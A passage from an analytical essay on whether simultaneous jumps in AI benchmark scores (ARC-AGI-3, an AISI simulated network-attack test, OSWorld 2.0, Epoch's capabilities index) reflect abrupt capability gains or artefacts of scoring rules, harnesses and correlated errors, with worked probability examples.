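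The harness makes a much larger difference. It is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember between moves. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% on a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies.

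The same two features had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 7.8% on the official harness and 38.3% on OpenAI's. That is nearly a fivefold difference, but the title of OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives a threefold one, so the two percentages may come from different sets of games. Either way, a chart that mixed harnesses could show a jump even if both points came from the same model.

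Astra's score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows, though more reasoning doesn't always raise it. On the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning turned off, 17.5% at the low setting, and 62.7% at the highest.

Companies may also have trained for this kind of game. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning. But The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed the model after ARC-AGI-3's format was public, and that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. When a Witness game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8. This suggests that part of the leap is specific to ARC-AGI-3, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on similar puzzles.

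### Thirty-two steps in a row

AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports two measures for the same runs on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines, and the model starts without a password and has to reach a protected database. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of the same model later finished 6 of 10, as AISI reported, while GPT-5.5 finished 3. If every step has the same chance of success p, whatever happened before it, the chance of finishing is p^32. Solving for p gives:

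| Runs finished | Success per step | Failure per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| 6 in 10 | 98.4% | 1.6% |

A gain of about 2 percentage points per step can therefore double the number of finished runs. But ten runs are too few to measure such a gain. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65%, which corresponds to 91.9% to 98.7% per step. The newer version's 98.4% falls inside that range, so the doubling could be largely luck.

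The improvement looks smaller when measured by steps completed than by finished runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in AISI's first comparison, completed 16 steps on average, or 50% of the attack, and Mythos Preview completed 22, or 69%. The share of runs finished rose from 0% to 30%, which looks like a new ability.

The zero may also be partly due to the small number of runs. If each run ends at the first failed step, a model that averages 16 steps has a success rate of about 95.3% per step and should finish 22% of its runs. It would still have about a 9% chance of finishing none of its ten runs.

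The independence assumption doesn't fit Mythos Preview very well. With 96.3% success per step, runs should complete about 18 steps on average, but they completed 22. The three finished runs account for 96 of the 220 completed steps. The other seven averaged nearly 18 steps, compared with the formula's prediction of about 12. The failures apparently came later in the attack than they would at a constant failure rate, perhaps because the later steps are harder.

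One difficult step could also produce the same finishing rates. A model that always succeeds at 31 steps and succeeds at the remaining one 30% of the time finishes 3 runs in 10. If its success rate on that step doubles to 60%, it finishes 6 in 10. A small improvement at every step could raise the finishing rate by the same amount. To tell these apart, AISI would have to publish where each run stopped and compare runs with the same token budget, since models complete more steps when they can generate more text.

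### Strict and partial scores on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 also allows a direct comparison of strict and partial credit. The original OSWorld gave full credit or none, while *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) lists partial reward among the new version's main improvements. The new version has 108 desktop computer tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). The tasks need more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original.

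*RSIAgent* (2026) writes out the two scores. If each of N tasks has a score s between 0 and 1, then

Partial = 100 × (sum of all s) / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) / N

A task that is 90% complete adds 0.9 of a task to the partial score and nothing to the strict, binary score.

*Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports both scores for two models. The larger, Qwen-CUA-Max, has more than a trillion parameters.

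| Model | Strict | Partial |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 18.5% | 48.4% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% |

Qwen-CUA earned an average of 37% of the credit on tasks it didn't fully complete, and the larger model earned 41%. So a model could make substantial progress on most tasks and still have a strict score near zero. Two models are too few to show whether the strict score jumps while the partial-credit score rises smoothly.

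Other published OSWorld 2.0 results include a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 72.6%. They belong to different models, so the 52-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the scoring rule. Results can also cover different tasks. *RSIAgent*, for example, used only the 82 that run offline.

### A steady index over leaping benchmarks

Epoch AI also publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale using their scores on many benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's overview). Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, or 14 by a later estimate that uses data to September 2026. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model a score of 167, which implies a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5.

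Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the statistical model behind the index:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A high slope means the questions are similar in difficulty, so scores rise from near zero to near 100% over a narrow range of capability. Ho and colleagues estimated all three quantities together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones.

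The formula shows how a benchmark score can jump while capability rises at a constant rate. The table uses two invented benchmarks, both with a difficulty of 160, and with slopes of 0.5 and 0.15 per point. Capability rises by 15 points a year.

| Month | Capability | Narrow benchmark (slope 0.5) | Wide benchmark (slope 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 4 | 150 | 1% | 18% |
| 8 | 155 | 8% | 32% |
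| 12 | 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 16 | 165 | 92% | 68% |
| 20 | 170 | 99% | 82% |

The narrow benchmark goes from 8% to 92% in eight months, though nothing about the model changes suddenly. The scores could even come from a partial-credit metric, because the formula uses only averages between 0 and 1.

ARC-AGI-3's rise looks similar if we convert each score s into log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), which increase linearly with capability in this formula. The five scores become −5.3, −4.2, −2.5, −0.8 and 0.5. Each new record added between 1.1 and 1.7, so no single step stands out. The comparison is rough because the models didn't appear at regular intervals and ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't success rates. But it suggests that the later increases look larger partly because the scores had left the flat part of an S-curve.

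But a steady index doesn't show that the leaps are artefacts. The fit estimates each benchmark's slope from the same scores that the slope helps to explain. If models suddenly acquire the skill that one benchmark tests and improve only a little elsewhere, the fit can give that benchmark a steep slope and leave the index almost unchanged. If its assumptions hold, a steady index can rule out an equally sudden gain across most of the benchmarks.

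If flawed questions or pass/fail metrics distort many of the scores that go into the index, they distort the index too, so it isn't an independent check on those scores. Epoch AI says that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which would lead the index to overestimate some models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) says that the index takes each model's best score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so a better choice of settings can look like greater capability.

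The choice of benchmarks also matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence without any model answering a new question. They also accept that one number can't capture everything. Their fit predicted too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

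The index is also least reliable for the hardest benchmarks, where forecasts would be most useful. In 2025, its difficulty estimates put these benchmarks, including FrontierMath Tier 4, far beyond the best models. Ho and colleagues suspected that the estimates were too high, because nearly all the available scores lay on the flat part of the curve.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the index's best score grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, an acceleration of 90%. The original evidence for this break was weak. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the historical data, and the second was 1.95 times as steep as the first, below the factor of 2 they required to count it as an acceleration.

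They had also tested the rule on simulated data in which capability grew at a constant rate. The rule still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% with the noise and the length of the period. A factor of 1.95 would appear by chance at least as often as a factor of 2. If the simulations resemble the real data, the result justifies looking further but doesn't prove a break.

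The early scores are imprecise too. Epoch AI's table gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7. That interval is wider than a year of progress at either rate. Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

Stronger evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and tested how well each curve predicted later data. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming. On the first three, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

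Progress on WeirdML didn't accelerate. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. The three measures on which progress did accelerate are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can easily train models by trial and error. The speed-up may therefore not extend to other kinds of work.

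Reasoning models also don't fit the April date well, since the first one in Epoch AI's table, o1-preview, came out in September 2024. This is a minor objection, because a fitted break in noisy data can easily be several months off.

Epoch AI cautiously offers METR's trend as support, calling the index's acceleration "consistent with" a 40% acceleration in METR's horizon, which it dates to October 2024. Ho and colleagues use the same phrase, but they cite a fall in METR's doubling time from 7 months to 4, an acceleration of 75%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days since 2019. The sources agree that the horizon's growth sped up, but they differ on how much and when.

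The two trends look different on a chart because the index rises in a straight line while the horizon grows exponentially. Epoch AI estimated that 5 index points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. At 8 points a year, the horizon would double every 7.5 months, and at 15 points a year, every 4 months, which is close to the change that Ho and colleagues cite. But this match isn't independent evidence, because the conversion comes from comparing the index with METR's results for the same models.

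The choice of tests could also make both trends bend. The index models every benchmark with an S-curve that varies only in difficulty and slope, and METR fits a similar curve to its tasks. If harder tests of reasoning and programming entered both collections around when developers began training models for those skills, both measures could rise faster than models' general ability.

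## How far do simultaneous jumps confirm each other?

Simultaneous jumps on several benchmarks could be evidence for three claims: that models improved, that they improved abruptly, or that they are now good enough for some real use. A shared pass/fail metric mainly weakens the evidence for abruptness. The jumps can still be good evidence that models improved and, in some cases, that they have become useful.

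### Better, suddenly better, or good enough

Suppose a small model scores 0% on three exact-match tests (arithmetic, word unscrambling and transliteration) and the next larger model scores 60% on all three. Exact match gives no credit for wrong answers, so the larger model gets far more questions right. Three tests are better evidence than one that the improvement is broad. Leaked test questions or a better harness could inflate all three scores at once, but both are unrelated to the metric.

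The smaller model's three scores of 0% don't show whether the improvement was abrupt, because its answers may have been nearly right or far off.

Whether a model is good enough depends on the job. Exact match is a sensible metric for someone who needs correct sums, as Wei argued. But a bookkeeper who needs 99% accuracy can't use a model that gets 60%, even if its score jumped to that level. A later model might reach 99% through slow gains, without a jump. The three tests could also share a weakness unrelated to their metric, such as using only short, tidy questions when the real work is long and messy.

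### From one jump to three

The more often benchmarks give misleading results together, the less their agreement adds to the case for an abrupt change. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

Suppose we start with a 10% probability that an abrupt change took place between two neighbouring models in a series. Suppose also that an abrupt change always makes a benchmark jump there, while smooth growth does so 30% of the time. In 1,000 such cases, 100 have an abrupt change and a jump. The other 900 have smooth growth, and 270 of them have a jump anyway. So a single jump raises the probability of an abrupt change to 100/370, or 27%.

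Now suppose three benchmarks jump. If false jumps are independent, smooth growth produces all three only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, or in about 24 of the 900 cases. The probability of an abrupt change is then 100/124, or about 80%. But if all false jumps share one cause, they always occur together, so smooth growth still produces all three in 270 cases and the probability stays at 27%.

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, for each jump. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, explain that the ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Three independent jumps together therefore have a ratio of about 37, which turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into about 4 to 1.

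The condition "once we know whether the hypothesis is true" matters because a real change is also a common cause, so we expect the benchmarks that respond to it to agree. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a real change only when something else, such as a shared metric, would also make them agree.

The starting probability matters too. If we had initially given an abrupt change a 50% chance, one jump would raise that to 77% and three independent jumps would raise it to 97%. Whether the jumps were independent would then make less difference.

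The strength of the evidence from simultaneous jumps also depends on how many benchmarks didn't jump. If a researcher tests ten benchmarks and false jumps are independent, smooth growth will produce three or more jumps 62% of the time. Reporting only the three that jumped would make an unremarkable result look like strong evidence.

### When some false jumps have a common cause

Most simultaneous jumps probably lie somewhere between full independence and a single common cause. Reliability engineers face the same problem when they install several pumps so that a power plant can keep running if one fails. The pumps can fail separately, but a design fault or a repeated maintenance error can disable all of them.

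The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (1989) describes the beta-factor model, a simple way to handle this. It credits the model to a 1975 conference paper by K. N. Fleming, who also co-wrote the procedures. The model assumes that a constant fraction β of each component's failures comes from a common cause, and that a common cause always disables the whole group. If each component fails with total probability Q, then

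probability of a separate failure = (1 − β) × Q

probability of a shared failure = β × Q

Suppose two pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If 10% of each pump's failures come from a common cause (β = 10%), they fail together about 11 times as often, nearly always because of that cause.

For benchmarks, a false jump takes the place of a failure. If smooth growth makes each benchmark jump with probability q, the probability that it makes all m benchmarks jump is approximately

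βq + ((1 − β)q)^m

With q = 0.3, β = 0.5 and three benchmarks, this gives 0.15 + 0.15³ = 0.153. Smooth growth then produces all three jumps in about 138 of the 900 cases, and the probability of an abrupt change is 100/238, or about 42%. The table shows results for other values, with the same 10% starting probability.

| Share of false jumps with a common cause (β) | 1 benchmark | 2 benchmarks | 3 benchmarks | 10 benchmarks |
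|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 55% | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 27% | 52% | 69% | 79% |
| 50% | 27% | 39% | 42% | 43% |
| 100% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

When half of the false jumps have a common cause, going from three benchmarks to ten adds only about one percentage point. The extra benchmarks make it even less likely that separate false jumps happened to coincide, but they don't help rule out a common cause.

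The model is too pessimistic for large groups, because a common cause doesn't always affect every member. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the model is reasonably accurate in some cases for up to three or four components, but generally overstates the risk for larger groups. It therefore probably understates the evidence from agreement among many benchmark results, such as those on the 44 MMLU subjects where Chinchilla beat chance.

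An extension called the multiple Greek letter model allows a cause to affect only part of a group. Suppose half of all false jumps still have a common cause, but only half of those come from a cause that affects all three benchmarks, and the rest come from causes that affect just two. The probability of an abrupt change after three jumps then rises from 42% to about 54%.

The engineers also distinguish the root cause of a failure from the coupling mechanism that spreads it to several components. For benchmarks, a pass/fail metric can be the root cause of false jumps, but on its own it produces them at different model sizes. A wide gap in the model series can be the coupling mechanism, because it makes jumps at different sizes look simultaneous. So β depends on the spacing of the models as well as the metric, and the same exact-match tests would show simultaneous false jumps less often in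 a series of closely spaced models.

Closer spacing would also lower q, the chance that smooth growth produces a jump between any two neighbouring models. If it cut q from 30% to 5%, a single jump would raise the probability of an abrupt change to 69%, compared with 42% after three jumps in the sparser series.

The 42% is not an estimate for real benchmarks. Engineers can estimate β from records of past failures. Estimating it for benchmarks would require a record of jumps that later tests showed to be false, including whether other benchmarks jumped falsely at the same time and for the same reason.

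### How different must the tests be?

Two benchmarks can cover different subjects without being independent. Stegenga and Menon distinguish evidence that depends on different materials, assumptions or theories from evidence that is probabilistically independent, and argue that the first doesn't guarantee the second. Law and biology questions have different content, for example, but a model may fail both because it can't answer with a letter.

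They use the mesosome as an example of several methods agreeing on a mistake. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using electron and light microscopes, and several ways of preparing samples, saw what looked like a new structure inside bacteria. They later tried to purify it and work out its function. Most scientists eventually decided that it was an artefact, partly because of new ways of preparing the bacteria. Adding another microscope hadn't helped, because the problem was how the samples were prepared. Similarly, ten exact-match benchmarks can't show whether exact match is hiding earlier progress.

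Jumps on two tests can each favour a real gain when considered separately, but count against it when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real gain makes a law test jump 50% of the time and a chemistry test jump 50% of the time, but makes both jump only 5% of the time, because developers usually improve one subject at a time. Without a real gain, a leak of both sets of answers makes both tests jump 20% of the time, and otherwise neither jumps. If we see a jump on one test without knowing the result of the other, it favours a real gain, because the jump is more likely with a real gain (50%) than without one (20%). But a jump on both tests is four times as likely without a real gain (20%) as with one (5%), so the two jumps together favour a leak.

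The tests don't need to differ in every way. Stegenga and Menon say a shared assumption is harmless if it is extremely well established. For example, if two benchmarks rely on the rules of addition to mark sums, nobody needs to worry that the rules are wrong. A shared metric is a problem because researchers have good reason to suspect that it creates some of the jumps.

Philosophers call the search for agreement between different methods robustness analysis. Wimsatt's *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) gives a simple argument for it. If n independent methods each mislead with probability p, the probability that they all mislead is pⁿ. But Wimsatt also warned of "illusory robustness", in which researchers presume independence without good enough evidence (quoted in Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen).

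In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach objects that some of the best examples of such reasoning don't involve independent errors. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He tried pollen from other plants and then powdered minerals, and saw the same motion each time. The experiments had a lot in common, so a fault in one would have cast doubt on the others. They were still useful together because each ruled out a possible explanation. The minerals, for example, ruled out a vital force in living matter as the cause of the motion.

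Schupbach therefore proposes judging diversity by its role in explanation. For benchmarks, this suggests counting the explanations that the tests rule out rather than the number of tests. Suppose that smooth growth produces an exact-match jump 30% of the time, but only 5% of those jumps also appear on a well-chosen continuous metric. If an abrupt change always produces a jump on both metrics, seeing both jumps raises the probability of an abrupt change from 10% to 88%. Under the 50% common-cause assumption, even ten exact-match jumps would raise it only to 43%. The 5% is also invented, and it would be much higher for a badly chosen metric.

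### Several measures of the same text

In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Noah Hong and Tao Hong base their argument on agreement between continuous measures. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare text one character at a time, and repeated the training with five seeds. At each checkpoint, they sampled 30,000 tokens from the model, split the text into words, and counted a word as correct if it appeared in the training text.

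The measures changed together around steps 230 to 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of different wrong words peaked near step 250 and then fell, while the number of different correct words began to grow faster. The training and validation losses stayed smooth. Hong and Hong write that the shared timing "rules out metric artifacts" and supports an abrupt reorganisation inside the model.

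Hong and Hong also counted the correct and wrong words in each stretch of 21 words and calculated each count's index of dispersion, which is the variance divided by the mean. The index equals 1 for a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a constant average rate. The index for correct words started near 1 and ended below it, while the index for wrong words started below 1 and ended near it. They treat this "dispersion flip" as a sign of the transition.

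But a rise in the share of correct words produces the flip almost automatically. If every word is either correct or wrong, the two counts in a stretch add up to 21. Suppose each word is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The number of correct words then has mean 21p and variance 21p(1 − p), so its dispersion is 1 − p. The number of wrong words has the same variance and mean 21(1 − p), so its dispersion is p.

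| Share of correct words (p) | Dispersion of correct words | Dispersion of wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A model that improved slowly from 10% to 90% would complete the flip without any sudden change. Another of their measures, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, would also change gradually. It measures how far the distribution of counts departs from a Poisson distribution, and as p rises, it increases for correct words and decreases for wrong ones. These measures are continuous, but they don't provide independent evidence of a transition, because they all depend on the same share of correct words.

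The way the researchers label words also imposes a pass/fail rule. The model writes one character at a time, but a word counts as correct only if all its characters fit together. If the model picks a fitting character 50% of the time, it spells a three-letter word correctly about 13% of the time. At 90%, it does so about 73% of the time. The metric explanation therefore roughly predicts both the smooth loss and the steep rise in word-based measures.

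Gradual learning could also explain the peak in the number of different wrong words. A model that writes only one or two letters at a time can make few distinct mistakes. When it tries longer words, it can misspell them in more ways. The mistakes then become rarer as its spelling improves.

It is harder to explain in the same way why the dispersion of correct words briefly returned towards 1 around the transition, while the divergence peaked. If the share of correct words was already substantial, they must have been clustered in some stretches of text. This might reflect a real change in how the model wrote. But both measures use the same word counts, so their agreement is little more evidence than either one alone.

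The five seeds make it unlikely that the pattern came from one lucky training run, but all five used the same text, model design and labelling rule. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one design on one dataset and that the link to changes inside the network is unresolved. Changes in attention patterns at the same steps would be better evidence than another statistic computed from the same words.

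### Checks that can separate the explanations

The table lists six checks to run when benchmarks jump together. Its predictions are for clear cases, in which either a pass/fail metric makes smooth growth look sudden or the underlying ability changes abruptly.

| Check | If growth is smooth | If the ability changes abruptly | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescore the same outputs with a continuous metric and compare them with guessing | Scores beat guessing and improve well before the jump | Scores stay at the level of guessing until the jump | Saved answers, and usually the model's probabilities |
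| Add questions | Rare successes appear in small models and increase steadily | Success rates break from their earlier trend at the jump | Access to run the models |
| Fill gaps in the model series | Scores rise over several sizes, often at different sizes for different benchmarks | A steep rise remains between close neighbours | New models, or an open series with many sizes |
| Vary the answer length | Longer answers improve at larger model sizes | All lengths start to improve at the same size | Access to run the models |
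| Repeat training with other seeds | Runs of the same size get similar scores | Runs near the threshold may split into successes and failures | Many complete training runs |
| Compare with an indicator that uses another scoring rule and other data | The other indicator improves gradually through the jump | The other indicator also breaks at the same model | Published scores, if a suitable indicator exists |

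For multiple-choice tests, the probability of the correct option is a useful continuous metric, as in Du et al.'s work on MMLU. If that probability stays flat until the jump, the models weren't slowly getting better at choosing the right option, though they may have known answers they couldn't yet give as a letter.

Adding questions is most useful when small models score exactly zero. If a model answers none of 100 questions correctly, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). If it answers none of 3,000 correctly, that limit falls to about 0.1%. The lower limit doesn't prove that the ability is absent, but it leaves less room for improvement too small for the benchmark to detect.

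Varying the answer length directly tests the multiplication behind the metric explanation. If the chance of getting each token right grows smoothly, exact match rises later on longer answers, as in the earlier example with answers of 5, 20 and 80 tokens. If that chance instead jumps from 50% to 99% between two models, exact match jumps between the same two models at all three lengths, from 3% to 95% on the 5-token answers, from almost zero to 82% on the 20-token answers and from almost zero to 45% on the 80-token answers.

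This check needs closely spaced models, since a wide gap between models could hide the staggering. It also assumes that the longer answers require more of the same skill. If five-digit sums need a method of carrying that shorter sums don't, their later improvement could reflect a second skill.

Repeated training runs can reveal that some runs succeed and others fail at the same model size, as Zhao and colleagues found in small models. A single run per size would miss this split. Five runs may be enough to show it near the point where half succeed, since all five would have the same outcome only about 6% of the time. Where only 10% succeed, all five would fail 59% of the time. Similar scores across runs don't prove that growth was smooth, because an abrupt change might happen at the same model size in every run.

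No single check is conclusive, because a continuous metric can average over many small jumps and a new indicator can have its own faults. The checks are more convincing together because they have different weaknesses. For example, neither pass/fail scoring nor a gap in the series can easily explain a rise that still appears on a continuous metric, occurs between two closely spaced models, and begins there for every answer length.

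### What outsiders can test

Filling gaps in a model series or repeating the training requires training new models with the same data and methods. For the largest commercial models, normally only the developer can do this. Outside researchers can do it with small models, or use open series such as Pythia, but results from small models may not carry over to much larger ones.

Outsiders can add questions and vary the answer length as long as a company lets them run the models. They can also rescore written answers with partial credit if they have the text. Rescoring multiple-choice answers by probability is harder because the company has to release the probabilities.

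Two benchmarks that jump together in a sparse model series may still have different thresholds, but published scores alone can help test this if there is a second series. If both benchmarks jump between the same two models from one developer, but one clearly jumps before the other in another developer's series, they are less likely to share a threshold. This is true even if parameter counts aren't comparable between the developers. However, different training data could also have changed the order.

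The analyst can also group every benchmark tested, including those without jumps, by scoring rule. The scoring rule is a more likely cause of the jumps if they appear only under exact match while related tests with partial credit improve steadily, and a less likely cause if they appear under several rules. The tests in different groups need to measure similar skills, because otherwise the tasks might explain the difference.

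Combined indicators need the same scrutiny. The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon both suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but they are separate evidence only to the extent that they use different tasks, scoring rules and models.

An analyst who lacks a good estimate of how often false jumps occur together should give a range of probabilities. In the invented example, the probability that an abrupt change occurred, given three jumps, ranges from 27% to 80%, depending only on how many false jumps have a common cause. Published scores can narrow that range if the benchmarks differ in relevant ways, but adding more benchmarks of the same kind may hardly change it.

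Published scores are more useful for judging whether a model is good enough for a job. If a company needs 95% of its invoices processed correctly, a strict score of 60% on a realistic invoice test shows that the model isn't ready to work unchecked, whether the score rose from zero suddenly or gradually. A score of 97% would be encouraging, but the company would still need to know whether the test invoices resembled its own and how serious the remaining errors would be.
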